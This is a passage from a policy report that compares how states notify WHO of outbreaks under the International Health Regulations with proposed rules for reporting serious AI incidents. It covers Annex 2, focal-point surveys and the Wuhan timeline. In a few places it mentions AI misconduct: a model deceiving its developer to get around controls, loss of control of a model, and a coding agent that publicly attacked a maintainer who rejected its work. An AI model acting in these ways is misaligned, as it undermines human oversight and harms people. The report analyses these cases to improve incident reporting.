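More recent evidence comes from a yearly exercise in WHO's Western Pacific region, in which all participating offices respond to the same simulated event. *Exercise Crystal* (Goddard, Khut and Samaan, 2025) reports that 96% of offices notified WHO in 2022, when the event was a novel influenza outbreak, and 91% in 2023, when it was a radiological event. Only 57% did so in 2024, when it was an outbreak of Oropouche, an emerging virus spread by insects. An office can fail to notify WHO for reasons other than poor judgement, but the gap suggests that good performance on one type of event may not carry over to another.

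Access to evidence also depends on the type of event. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 133 focal points. Of these, 95% said they could get data on a new influenza subtype, but only 39% said so for chemical contamination and 29% for a radiation spill. Most found Annex 2 fully relevant to influenza, but fewer than half found it fully relevant to chemicals. Half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases. Still, 76% of focal points that had notified an event based the decision mostly or completely on Annex 2, according to *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*. For AI incidents, access to evidence would probably be closer to that for chemicals than for influenza.

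### Definitions of a serious AI incident

Under the AI Act, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system counts as serious if it results, even indirectly, in one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

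California's SB 53 has a narrower category, the critical safety incident. It includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It also includes losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury. Theft of a model's weights (the internal parameters that make it work) counts only if death, injury or property damage follows, according to Gomez and colleagues, who examined both laws as they stood in April 2026. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls is the only kind of event that counts without actual harm.

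A single death can make an incident "serious" in Europe, but 40 deaths from faulty triage would fall below California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Even 60 deaths probably wouldn't count, because California's law limits catastrophic risks to a few kinds, such as expert help with a biological weapon.

The OECD's common reporting form sets no threshold for deciding whether to report an incident. Its 29 criteria help an official describe what happened once someone has decided to report it.

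### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure for the decision itself. They collected 27 possible considerations from AI rules, incident databases and older systems in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor works through these in order:

1. **Causation.** Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
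2. **Scope.** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm happened, and did it reach one of the top two of five levels of severity?
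6. **Cross-border spread.** Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The assessor then escalates the incident if it needs international coordination, issues an alert if other countries should have the information or the affected country needs support, or discards it. The researchers applied these steps to ten incidents, varying the details to see when the result would change.

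| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage by Chinese-linked hackers using Claude Code | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Sexual deepfakes from Grok, at up to 6,700 images an hour | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
| Influence campaigns with funding from Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Pattern, cross-border spread and irreversibility |
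| Websites that seeded chatbots' training data with Kremlin propaganda | Escalate | Pattern, cross-border spread and irreversibility |
| Exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss with little actual harm |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Warning sign below the threshold for escalation |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmation that AI was involved |
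| Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| School shooting by a user whose violent chats OpenAI allegedly did not report | Discard | AI might have revealed the danger but did not cause it |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. The deepfake and chatbot results are less certain than the table suggests. No single image or conversation was severe enough, so both results depended on grouping many of them together. Gomez and colleagues report that each group passed the severity test, but also that neither reached the required level in any one category of harm and that their scale has no way to add up harm across categories. They seem to have passed both groups on their own judgement rather than by their written rule.

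A weak authority is most likely to struggle with the causation criterion, because it comes first and often requires evidence that the authority lacks. An unknown cause was enough to end the assessment in the ricin case, although under Annex 2 it is a reason to assess an event further. The criteria treat a lack of national capacity as a reason for international coordination, but only at the sixth step, which an incident may never reach.

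The researchers chose the ten test incidents and applied their own criteria to them. No independent panel decided the right answers, so nobody can calculate the criteria's sensitivity or specificity. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. There appears to be no AI equivalent of the survey by Haustein and colleagues, in which many national offices judged the same events, so it is unknown whether officials in different countries would agree.

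### Four ways that rules miss incidents

The exercise was more useful for showing where existing rules fail. Gomez and colleagues describe four design patterns that lead to under-detection.

The AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. A developer that notices the theft of a model's weights can't see what the thieves do with them, so by the time anyone confirms harm it may be too late to act. The researchers would drop the requirement for confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. Annex 2 already takes this approach to smallpox, for which even a single case must be reported.

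Both laws also assess each incident separately. SB 53's threshold refers to a single incident, and the AI Act has no working rule for combining several. But the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, known as DORA, requires firms to add together related incidents that share a root cause. Assessing incidents separately is a particular problem for small countries, because an official there may see only one case of a fault that has caused dozens of incidents elsewhere, and may reasonably dismiss it.

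Some thresholds are nearly impossible to test in the time available. To decide whether an AI failure breached obligations that protect fundamental rights, someone first has to identify the obligations and work out what would breach each one. California's numerical thresholds are much easier to check, but they exclude a great deal of harm. DORA's thresholds fall between these two, and an official could apply them with a spreadsheet. They include more than 100,000 affected clients, a disruption longer than 24 hours, and effects in at least two member states.

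The fourth pattern is to treat continuing harm as a series of events. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This problem has no start date or single location. Because it always crosses borders, an official who applied the cross-border criterion literally would never stop escalating it.

Gomez and colleagues propose copying how banks handle fraud. Banks expect some losses and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, companies and governments would have to agree on categories of harm and monitor them continuously before setting tolerances. A few developers hold most of the necessary data, so a low-capacity state could hardly do this alone.

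Developers don't see every incident either. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that some state-run influence campaigns produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and investigative journalists found them.

### The hospital triage tool under both procedures

In the earlier hypothetical example, a provincial hospital's triage tool runs on a foreign company's model. In the three weeks after an update, staff find nine sepsis patients whom the tool had ranked as not urgent, two of whom died. Hospitals in other countries may be running the same update. The national AI authority has two analysts and no legal power over the provider.

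The IHR were not designed for software faults, but the four questions need little adaptation. The table shows how much of the assessment the two analysts could complete without help.

| Question | What the office can establish | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| *Annex 2, adapted* | | |
| Serious? | Yes: two deaths, and it needs outside help to investigate | Nothing essential |
| Unusual? | Probably, after comparing these cases with last year's | What the update changed |
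| Risk of spread abroad? | Likely, if the company advertises foreign customers | Which customers run the same version |
| Risk of restrictions? | Yes, since the suspect product is an import | Nothing essential |
| *Gomez and colleagues* | | |
| Causation | A suspicion, from the patients' charts and the timing | Logs of inputs, scores and model versions |
| Scope | A civilian hospital, so no military exclusion | Nothing essential |
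| Immediate escalation | No sign of weapons, theft or loss of control | Confirmation, if in doubt |
| Pattern | Similar cases at home | Complaints from other customers |
| Harm | Deaths and injuries at one hospital | The total across all customers |
| Cross-border spread | It cannot repair the model itself | A list of affected countries |
| Irreversibility | The deaths are permanent, with no obvious effects abroad | Little |
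| Near miss | Patients whom nurses treated in time despite a low rank | Whether other products share the weakness |

Under the adapted Annex 2, the office would have to notify because it can answer yes to at least two questions on the first day, before the provider has replied to an email.

Under the eight criteria, the result depends on how strictly the analysts treat causation. If they require confirmation, they discard the case, as the researchers discarded the ricin plot. If they accept a reasonable suspicion, the case probably becomes an alert, because it matters to other countries but two deaths at one hospital may not reach the severity threshold. It becomes an escalation only if the provider or another country reveals that the same thing is happening elsewhere.

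This comparison is a little unfair to Gomez and colleagues. States use Annex 2 to tell WHO about events that *may* be an international emergency, and WHO then decides which ones are. The eight criteria are for deciding whether countries need to coordinate a response, which reasonably calls for more evidence. An alert would also get the hospital most of what it needs. Still, an authority that can't obtain logs should be able to send its first message without them. It could then ask the provider narrow questions, such as which other hospitals installed the update and whether any had complained.

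The legal definitions would help this office very little. If the tool contributed to the deaths, the case would meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, but the Act does not require anyone to notify a country outside the EU. The case would fall far below California's threshold.

### A short list or a test of judgement

An authority with two analysts might prefer a short list of events that it must always report. Applying the list would take less expertise, and a junior official could do it at night. A list also gives the authority some protection against a reluctant minister, who would have less to argue about. The polio result suggests that a list would not be foolproof, but offices agreed much more on obvious events than on debatable ones.

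A list of reportable incidents can miss new kinds of incident because it has to be written before they occur. Under the previous International Health Regulations, states had to report only a few named diseases, and SARS wasn't one of them when it appeared in 2003. The 2005 revision added SARS to a new list and, more importantly, added the four questions for assessing events that weren't on it. AI changes faster than diseases do. Few people drawing up a list in 2020 would have thought to include a coding agent that researches and publicly attacks a volunteer who rejected its work.

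A list for small offices would also have to name events that those offices can observe. The three conditions for immediate escalation in the framework by Gomez and colleagues are sensible, but usually only the developer would know whether they had been met. More useful entries might be a death in which a hospital suspects an AI system was involved, an AI system failure that interrupts payments or the electricity supply, or a warning from a provider that a fault affects users in the country.

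A test that relies on judgement can catch events that nobody foresaw, but it also leads to more disagreement and more false alarms. An office that must assess every odd event may also fall behind. The false alarms mostly burden whoever receives the notifications, and an international body with trained staff can sort doubtful cases with less effort than 190 small offices would need to avoid sending them.

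Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations combines a fixed list with a set of questions about the event, and an AI version could do the same with fewer questions. An office would report anything on a short list, plus any serious event that it suspects involves AI and cannot investigate alone. It would already have the facts needed to apply both rules. The receiving body would need enough staff to handle many reports that turn out not to matter. When Edelstein and colleagues applied Annex 2 to real outbreaks, nearly two thirds of the alarms turned out not to matter.

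## How health focal points performed before COVID-19

After an office has used Annex 2 to recognise a notifiable event, it still needs someone on duty, a working connection and often permission from other officials before it can tell WHO. By the end of 2019, the health focal points had been doing this work for twelve years, and review committees and outside researchers had studied them several times. There is therefore fairly good evidence about which of these the offices had.

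### Why a slow state can still meet the 24-hour limit

Article 4 of the International Health Regulations requires states to keep a focal point reachable at all times, and Article 6 requires them to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event. That assessment may come long after the first patient falls ill or the health ministry first hears of the event.

The time limit for notifying WHO starts once a state has assessed an event, because nobody can know before then whether the event is notifiable. A limit that ran from the first case would put a state in breach before any official had heard of the outbreak. But starting the limit at assessment allows a slow state to comply. Suppose several people fall ill on 1 March, a district doctor alerts the ministry on 8 March, samples reach a laboratory on 15 March, and officials finish their assessment on 20 March. If they notify WHO the next morning,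 they have met the limit even though the outbreak began almost three weeks earlier.

The state in this example misses the separate 48-hour target for assessing urgent reports, but that counts as a lack of capacity, not a late notification. The state also decides when its assessment is complete. An official in no hurry can ask for another round of tests, and WHO would struggle to show that they were unnecessary. This problem would probably be worse under an AI treaty that copied Article 6, because an authority waiting for a foreign provider's logs could keep assessing for months.

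### What the offices reported in 2019

The most detailed evidence comes from a study that WHO commissioned shortly before the pandemic. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) summarises the study's two parts, an online survey and a set of interviews. In October and November 2019, the team invited all 196 states to answer 56 questions in any of six languages. Each focal point could send one set of answers, from one official or from the staff together. The team received 121 sets, 105 of them complete.

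The table arranges the results by the steps in the reporting process. For each possible cause of delay, the figure is the share of offices that thought it could have affected whether they notified on time.

| Step | What the focal points answered |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the event | 31% named weak surveillance as a possible cause of delay |
| Word reaches the office | 55% thought that most or all of their colleagues in other relevant ministries knew how and when to contact them |
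| The office recognises that the event matters abroad | 93% were mostly or entirely familiar with their required functions; 96% had the expertise to discuss an event with WHO |
| The office is allowed to report | Over 35% needed clearance from other ministries or agencies; 41% named their lack of authority as a possible cause of delay |
| The office is willing to report | 53% named concern about how WHO would use the information, 45% confidentiality, 40% the country's image, and 33% tourism or trade |
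| The report arrives in time | Over 10% had no system for being reachable at all times; about 17% had inadequate IT |

Knowledge of the rules was the strongest part, but the 93% figure overstates its depth. 53% of offices named uncertainty about how to report an event as a possible cause of delay. Lack of practice may explain some of this uncertainty, since 13% of offices had never notified WHO of anything, and an official who knows the job description well can still hesitate over the first real case.

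Supplying contact details was easier than keeping someone available to answer. By 2017, nearly every office had given WHO round-the-clock contact details, but in 2019 more than a tenth of respondents had no system to ensure that WHO could always reach them.

Most offices (69%) said they usually notified WHO within 24 to 48 hours of deciding that an event was notifiable, and 28% said they took 48 to 72 hours. It is hard to tell how many of the first group met the 24-hour limit, but the second group, by its own account, routinely missed it, perhaps without realising. Only 5% said they had ever decided against notifying a potential international emergency. Most of the reasons they gave were mundane, such as a local outbreak with no risk of spreading abroad, but one respondent mentioned fear of the consequences.

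These are the offices' own accounts, given to researchers paid by WHO. The team promised anonymity, but some officials may still have given the answers they thought they should give. A bigger problem is that 75 states did not respond. An office with no staff is presumably among the least likely to complete a long questionnaire, so the results may well make the network look better than it is. If all 75 also lacked a system for being reached at any time, the share of states without one would be around 45% instead of a little over 10%. That is an extreme assumption, but it is consistent with the survey results.

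The results also pool rich and poor states. They can't show whether the offices with poor IT were the same ones that needed a minister's permission. This matters for an AI network because an office with both problems would need more than new equipment.

### What focal points said in interviews

The interviews show more clearly how clearance worked. The researchers invited 40 focal points to hour-long interviews and completed 25, covering every WHO region. Many of these offices could not notify WHO until one or more authorities outside the health sector had approved. Some ministries checked whether the information was accurate, while others considered how notifying WHO might harm the country. The people deciding often knew little about the Regulations, and some focal points had no access to these decision-makers.

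Asking other ministries to check a report can make it more accurate. A ministry of agriculture, for example, may know more than the health ministry about an infection that came from livestock. But asking them to weigh the harm the report might cause gives officials with no responsibility for the outbreak a reason to delay it. After an AI incident, an economics ministry might have a similar reason to delay a report if it had just persuaded the provider to open a data centre.

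The interviews also show a gap between offices in richer and poorer countries that the survey could not. In WHO's *Make Me Smarter on IHR*, a podcast about the study, Kumanan Wilson said that higher-income countries often had entire departments for the Regulations, while in some low- and middle-income countries a single person was the focal point. If that person was away for a few days, he said, the job might pass to someone who knew little or nothing about it. Sam Halabi added that 22 of the interviewed offices were in health ministries. He said staff there valued WHO's training and wanted WHO to offer it to ministries of finance and the environment too.

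Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that states had intentionally broken the Regulations. This is only mildly reassuring, because they interviewed the focal points who send notifications, not the officials in other ministries who might block one. A focal point might be reluctant to accuse a superior, or might never have heard about the event.

The team thought the quickest improvements would be a new edition of WHO's guide for focal points, more translations, and better training that staff could use offline. In the longer term, it wanted WHO to share examples of laws, agreements between ministries and other arrangements that had helped offices get approval faster. It warned that WHO would have to do this carefully, because governments regard their internal hierarchy as their own business.

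The quick improvements mostly strengthen the step that was already strongest. They would help a new employee but do little for an experienced one who is waiting for approval. WHO had a toolkit to help states write the Regulations into national law, which could have addressed the problem of authority more directly. However, 23% of surveyed offices did not know it existed, and most that had used it found it only somewhat useful or worse.

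### The same diagnosis for a decade

The 2006 article *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* predicted such problems before the Regulations took effect, citing technical, financial, governance, legal and political obstacles.

The first review committee examined the Regulations after the 2009 influenza pandemic. Its report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), called the network of focal points an early success. By October 2010, all but one of the 194 states then bound by the Regulations had set up a focal point, although five said theirs was not yet available around the clock. During the pandemic, the focal points gave WHO a quick way to reach the right people in almost every government. The United States, Mexico and Canada notified WHO promptly in the first days, with much informal contact alongside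 the official messages.

The committee was less impressed with the offices as a source of early warning. In a survey by Anema and colleagues, which the committee considered, 40% of offices needed clearance from two or three people or offices, which contributed to delays. The committee wrote that some countries seemed to have a high threshold for notification, which might mean a risk of political interference in what should be a scientific assessment. About half of the states had changed their laws to accommodate the Regulations.

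A year later, Hardiman (2012), in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, gave a similar account from inside WHO. Some contact details did not work when WHO needed them urgently, and states were often late in answering its questions. Hardiman attributed part of this to offices that lacked authority or access to anyone who had it. These offices generally saw the value of working with other ministries but lacked the standing to call them to a meeting.

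States had until June 2012 to build the eight basic capacities that the Regulations require, such as laboratories and surveillance. The 2016 article *The Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in West Africa* reports that fewer than 20% had fully developed all eight by then. Many asked for more time, and the committee that considered second extensions of the deadline named the focal points' insufficient capacity and authority as one of the main obstacles. The next committee, which reviewed the response to Ebola, found that many focal points still lacked authority, training and resources, and that senior officials knew little about their purpose.

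In the 2019 survey, over 35% of offices still needed clearance from other ministries or agencies. The 40% from a decade earlier came from a different question, so the two figures can't show whether clearance became less common. They do suggest that three committees had not solved the problem. WHO could rewrite its guide and run more workshops, but only a national government could let its focal point write to WHO without clearance.

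### Who told WHO first

Surveys show what offices believe about themselves. WHO's event records show whether they were the first to tell it about an outbreak.

Initially, focal points were seldom the first to tell WHO about an event. Between June 2007, when the Regulations took effect, and January 2009, WHO recorded 684 events, and a focal point was the first to report 107 of them, or 16%. In 2009 the share was 33%, slightly less than the 35% that WHO found in public sources such as news websites. Other parts of the affected country's government supplied another 7%, and most of the rest came from WHO's own offices and other UN agencies. Hardiman likewise describes the focal points in the early years as mainly supplying official and accurate information about events that WHO had first heard of informally, often from the media.

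The figures for 2018 look better in the two regions with usable data. WHO (2020) reported that focal points and national governments were the first source for 50 of the 76 confirmed events in the Americas (66%) and 28 of the 38 in Europe (74%). These percentages combine focal points with other government sources and leave out events that WHO could not confirm, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. However, the most comparable figure for 2009 is about 40%, and differences in counting probably do not explain the whole increase.

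Africa's record is much harder to interpret because WHO's database usually credits WHO for reports that began with the region's focal points. They send reports to the WHO office in their own country, which passes them to the regional office. The database listed a focal point or government as the first source for only 2 of the region's 114 confirmed events in 2018, which understates how many the states reported. The region with the most low-income states therefore has the least useful data on this question. About a quarter of its events that year entered WHO's records after the regional office saw them in the media and asked the state to confirm them.

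Focal points also varied in how quickly they answered WHO's questions. In 2018 the regional office for the Americas asked them to verify 36 events. It received useful information within 24 hours for 14 (39%), but waited more than 48 hours for 19 and got no answer about one. The share answered within 24 hours had been 52% in 2015 and 28% in 2016, so focal points were not steadily improving. In Europe, 8 of 12 replies came within 24 hours, though with so few requests, two or three slow focal points could have changed the result a lot.

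Of the 6,360 events that WHO recorded worldwide from 2001 to 2018, it classed 331, about 5%, as unverifiable because the responsible authorities had not supplied the information to confirm them. WHO had heard of these events some other way, but an outbreak that nobody reported would not appear in its records or in the percentages for first sources.

Journalists and other outsiders also told the public about many outbreaks. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) examined 266 outbreaks from 1996 to 2009. Nongovernmental sources were the first to make 39% of them public, a median of 23 days after the outbreak began. For outbreaks that governments announced first, the median was 33 days, but the difference was not statistically significant. Governments became faster over the period, and nongovernmental sources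 appeared to as well, though less clearly.

### How long reports took

The 24-hour limit starts so late that researchers have to measure speed from an earlier date. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) used the estimated start of 347 outbreaks that WHO had announced publicly. The median time from that start was 20 days until someone discovered the outbreak, 32 days until it became public and 49 days until WHO announced it. The last figure includes WHO's own delays, so states were not responsible for all of it.

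The time to discovery fell by about 5.5% a year, while the time to public communication fell by 2.5%. Discovery was significantly quicker after the Regulations took effect in June 2007 than before, but public communication was not. The Regulations do not deserve much credit for the faster discovery, because the improvement was even larger when the researchers divided the period at June 2005 instead. The SARS epidemic of 2003 and the spread of the internet may have mattered more.

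Kluberg and colleagues point out that before officials announce an outbreak, they must not only discover it but also recognise how serious it is and be willing to expose it. In Africa the median time to discovery was 27 days and the median time to public communication was 43, compared with 5 and 19 in the Western Pacific. The gap between the two stages was therefore about two weeks in both regions, though subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate. Most of Africa's extra delay seems to have come before discovery.

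*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) covers 296 outbreaks that states reported between 2017 and 2019. It measures how long national authorities took to learn of an outbreak after its first case, and how long the state then took to tell WHO.

| Year the outbreak began | Median days from first case to national detection | Median days from national detection to WHO notification |
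|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14 | 1 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 |

States appear to have become better at finding outbreaks but worse at reporting them, and the slower reporting may partly result from the earlier detection. An official who hears of an outbreak on the fourth day has fewer cases and laboratory results than one who hears on the fourteenth, and may need longer to decide whether it is notifiable. The two medians add up to about 15 days in 2017 and 8 in 2019, so WHO was probably hearing of outbreaks sooner overall. The data do not record when each state finished its assessment, so the four-day waits may all have complied with Article 6.

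The study found no significant link between a country's income and how long it took to notify WHO. The median was three days in low-income countries and two in richer ones. Health spending made no clear difference either. This is only weak evidence against assuming that poor states report slowly, because the margin of error was wide enough to allow for a substantial difference and a fifth of the outbreaks had no usable notification date.

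The study could also include only outbreaks that WHO knew about. Six of the region's 47 states had no known outbreaks that began in those three years: São Tomé and Príncipe, Guinea-Bissau, Gabon, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea and Eswatini. Several are very small, and some may have had no outbreaks. Others may have missed an outbreak or chosen not to report one.

Researchers know even less about the events that focal points consider but do not report. Talwar and Kirk (2026) note in *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023* that it is unclear what kinds of events reach these offices and how staff decide whether to notify WHO. An AI network could avoid this gap if each office kept a short record of every case it considered, including those it did not report.

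### Lack of staff, lack of permission and fear of the cost

Outbreak researchers often divide the causes of late reporting into two kinds. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a 2024 study protocol, separates a state's capacity to detect and report an outbreak internally from its willingness to tell other countries. The focal points' experience supports treating legal authority as a third cause, because an official may want to report and know how, but still be waiting for another ministry to agree.

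In the 2019 survey, offices named a lack of authority (41%) and political challenges (41%) as possible causes of delay more often than a lack of money (34%) or staff (31%). This ordering is more believable because officials have reason to blame shortages instead of their superiors. But the offices with the fewest staff may not have answered. The survey therefore suggests that getting permission was a serious problem in many offices that functioned reasonably well, but it is weaker evidence that permission was a bigger problem than staffing everywhere.

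States also had some reason to fear reporting. During the 2009 pandemic, several countries restricted travel or trade in ways WHO had not recommended. The Regulations did not prevent these restrictions, although some countries relented after WHO contacted them. *The Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in West Africa* suggests that worries about trade, tourism and leaders' popularity may have contributed to the late reporting of that epidemic. A state that reports an outbreak bears these losses itself, while its neighbours get much of the benefit.

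To limit the harm that reporting could cause, WHO usually sought the affected state's agreement before telling other countries about an event. This may have made some states more willing to report, but it could also delay the warning to other countries. In 2019, more than half of the offices were still concerned about what WHO would do with their information. Reporting sometimes brought help from WHO, as it did for 28 of the 107 events that focal points were first to report in the early years. For a government with few specialists, the prospect of help may be a better reason to report than a legal duty that nobody enforces.

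An AI network could probably repeat the health network's early success fairly quickly. Nearly every state named a health office within about three years, and staff learned the rules. But those offices were mostly inside health ministries that already had doctors, laboratories and some experience of tracking disease. A new AI authority would often have to get the facts from a foreign company and then get its own government's permission to report them.

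## Health notification during and after COVID-19

A few weeks after the 2019 survey of focal points closed, doctors in Wuhan were treating patients with an unexplained pneumonia. Chinese scientists sequenced almost the whole genome of the new virus within days of the first official alert, so low capacity does not explain why other governments waited weeks for some basic facts. In later outbreaks, South Africa and Guinea reported quickly, while Tanzania at first denied an outbreak that WHO had already heard about.

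### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

The fullest account is the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021). The panel, which WHO's Director-General set up at the request of member states, used published studies, interviews, submissions from governments and WHO's internal correspondence. WHO (2020) gives a timeline of its own actions, with all dates in Geneva time. The table draws on both.

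| Date | Events in China and elsewhere | WHO's actions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December | Start of the period in which Wuhan hospitals admit 41 patients whom later tests show to have COVID-19 | |
| 24 December | Doctors send a sample from a patient who is not responding to treatment to a private laboratory | |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends two urgent notices to the city's hospitals | |
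| 31 December | A business news site reports on one notice; the commission then publishes a bulletin on 27 cases | Learns of the cluster |
| 1–2 January | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences almost the whole genome | Asks China for information, then repeats the request |
| 3 January | Chinese officials brief WHO on 44 cases | |
| 5 January | A Shanghai centre's genome sequence goes to a public database, which releases it on 11 January | Alerts all governments |
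| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China | |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus spreads between people | First mission arrives in Wuhan |
| 22–23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown on the 23rd | Emergency Committee fails to agree |
| 30 January | 98 cases in 18 countries outside China | Director-General declares an international emergency |

By the end of December, doctors in Wuhan knew that many patients had visited the same seafood market but some had not. In one family, a woman had been there and her husband and son had not, yet all three had similar chest scans. Sequencing had also found signs of a new virus resembling SARS. In the panel's view, person-to-person spread was not certain in December, but there were signs that it was likely.

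On these facts, the cluster seems to have been notifiable by 31 December at the latest, because it was unusual and was making people seriously ill, and two yes answers are enough under Annex 2. However, in neither account did WHO first learn of the cluster through a notification from China's focal point. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* describes how the urgent notices leaked online and how medical workers, including the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang, discussed the cases in chat groups. On 3 January, the same day Chinese officials were briefing WHO, Wuhan police reprimanded Li for spreading rumours.

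Accounts differ on who alerted WHO. An earlier WHO chronology gave the impression that China did. The revised version credits WHO's own office in China, which found the Wuhan commission's bulletin on a website, AFP reported in Dawn. The Independent Panel describes three routes by which the news reached WHO on 31 December. The first was the bulletin. The second was a translated news report on ProMED, an online service that circulates news of outbreaks, which WHO's software for scanning public sources picked up. The third was an email from Taiwan's disease control agency, which had also seen the news and asked WHO about it. WHO's timeline says only that several health authorities asked for information, and does not name Taiwan, which is not a member state.

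All three routes depended on officials or journalists in China making something public. The Chinese state did make some disclosure, since the bulletin came from a local government, but posting it on a city website did not amount to notifying WHO, which had to find it.

### The backup in Articles 9 and 10

The Regulations provide for cases where a state does not report an outbreak. Article 9 lets WHO consider reports from other sources, such as news media, laboratories or aid workers, but WHO must consult the affected state and try to verify a report before acting on it. Under the same article, other states should also report risks they discover outside their own territory, within 24 hours where practicable, if the evidence is an infected traveller, a disease-carrying animal or insect, or contaminated goods.

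Article 10 sets out the verification procedure:

1. WHO asks the state to verify a report of an event that may be an international emergency.
2. The state has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request, and to supply the public health information it has.
3. WHO offers to help assess the risk of international spread.
4. If the state refuses the offer, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the risk is great enough to justify this.

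The time limit for answering a WHO request starts when WHO makes the request, so a slow domestic assessment does not postpone it, as it can with the 24-hour limit for notification. This makes a state's compliance much easier to check, provided everyone agrees on when WHO made the request.

WHO's timeline and the panel's account differ slightly on the Wuhan case. WHO's timeline lists requests for information on 1 and 2 January and a reply on 3 January. The panel dates the formal request under Article 10 to 3 January, the day of China's briefing. On the panel's dates, China met the 24-hour limit. If the 1 January request counted, the reply took about two days and was late. The time difference between Geneva and Beijing could move an event by one date, but would not settle whether the reply was late. Michael Ryan, WHO's emergencies chief, said later in 2020 that the Chinese authorities had responded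 immediately once WHO asked them to verify the report, which fits the panel's version.

The Congressional Research Service reports that WHO headquarters told its China office on 31 December to request verification. If the formal request went out only on 3 January, WHO caused part of the early delay. Informal messages may well have seemed more tactful, and perhaps quicker, but they did not start the legal time limit.

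The backup worked very well for finding out that something was happening. WHO knew about the cluster one day after Wuhan alerted its own hospitals, and it had warned every government by 5 January. Before that warning, Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced by 1 January that they would screen travellers, and Thailand had activated its emergency operations centre by 4 January.

The backup was much less useful for finding out what the disease was like. WHO could ask for details but could not send inspectors without China's consent. On 15 January it reached an agreement to visit Wuhan. It received a more complete list of cases on the 16th and arrived on the 20th. The genome became public nine days after the Wuhan institute sequenced most of it. The panel's companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), found that information about cases was not available quickly enough and that some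 duties to share it were too vague.

This left WHO passing on the affected state's version of events. On 14 January it tweeted that China's preliminary investigations had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission", though at a press briefing the same day it said limited transmission was certainly possible. The panel thought WHO could have advised governments to assume the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise. The panel acknowledged that this was partly hindsight, but other respiratory viruses had already given good reason for the assumption. It also described the Regulations as a conservative instrument that constrains rapid action.

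### What delayed the facts, and what followed the alarm

*The Lancet Commission on lessons for the future*, another large review of the pandemic, lists the lack of timely notification first among the failures of international cooperation. Who in China caused the delay is less clear. In an episode of WHO's podcast recorded after the pandemic began, Sam Halabi, who helped run the 2019 survey, said there was evidence that provincial or city officials had been unsure what to do with the information under the national reporting rules. He added that nobody yet knew the precise chronology. His colleague Kumanan Wilson said that states need some time to establish how serious a threat is, but may also hesitate to report something uncertain that could hurt them.

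These explanations call for different remedies, since a city official who does not know the procedure needs clearer rules and one who fears a superior's reaction needs protection. The reprimand of Li suggests that fear was at least part of the problem, though it does not explain why a national office waited. More laboratory equipment would have helped with neither problem, because the laboratories were already working faster than the officials.

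Faster notification might also have helped less than one would hope. WHO's Emergency Committee, a group of 15 outside experts, split evenly on 23 January over whether the outbreak was an international emergency. Several members thought they had too little information for a yes-or-no decision with no intermediate warning. The panel believes the outbreak probably met the criteria by the committee's first meeting on 22 January, eight days before WHO declared an emergency. Even after the declaration, most governments did too little, and many acted only once their hospitals were filling up. On 11 March, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic, partly out of alarm at the inaction.

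An AI network could usefully copy Articles 9 and 10 of the International Health Regulations almost word for word, but it would have fewer unofficial reports to act on. The Wuhan outbreak became visible because dozens of patients were in city hospitals and a notice about them had gone to many people, any of whom could leak it. An AI failure could easily have fewer witnesses, and if word of it never gets out, an international body has no report to ask the state to verify.

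### South Africa and the cost of reporting early

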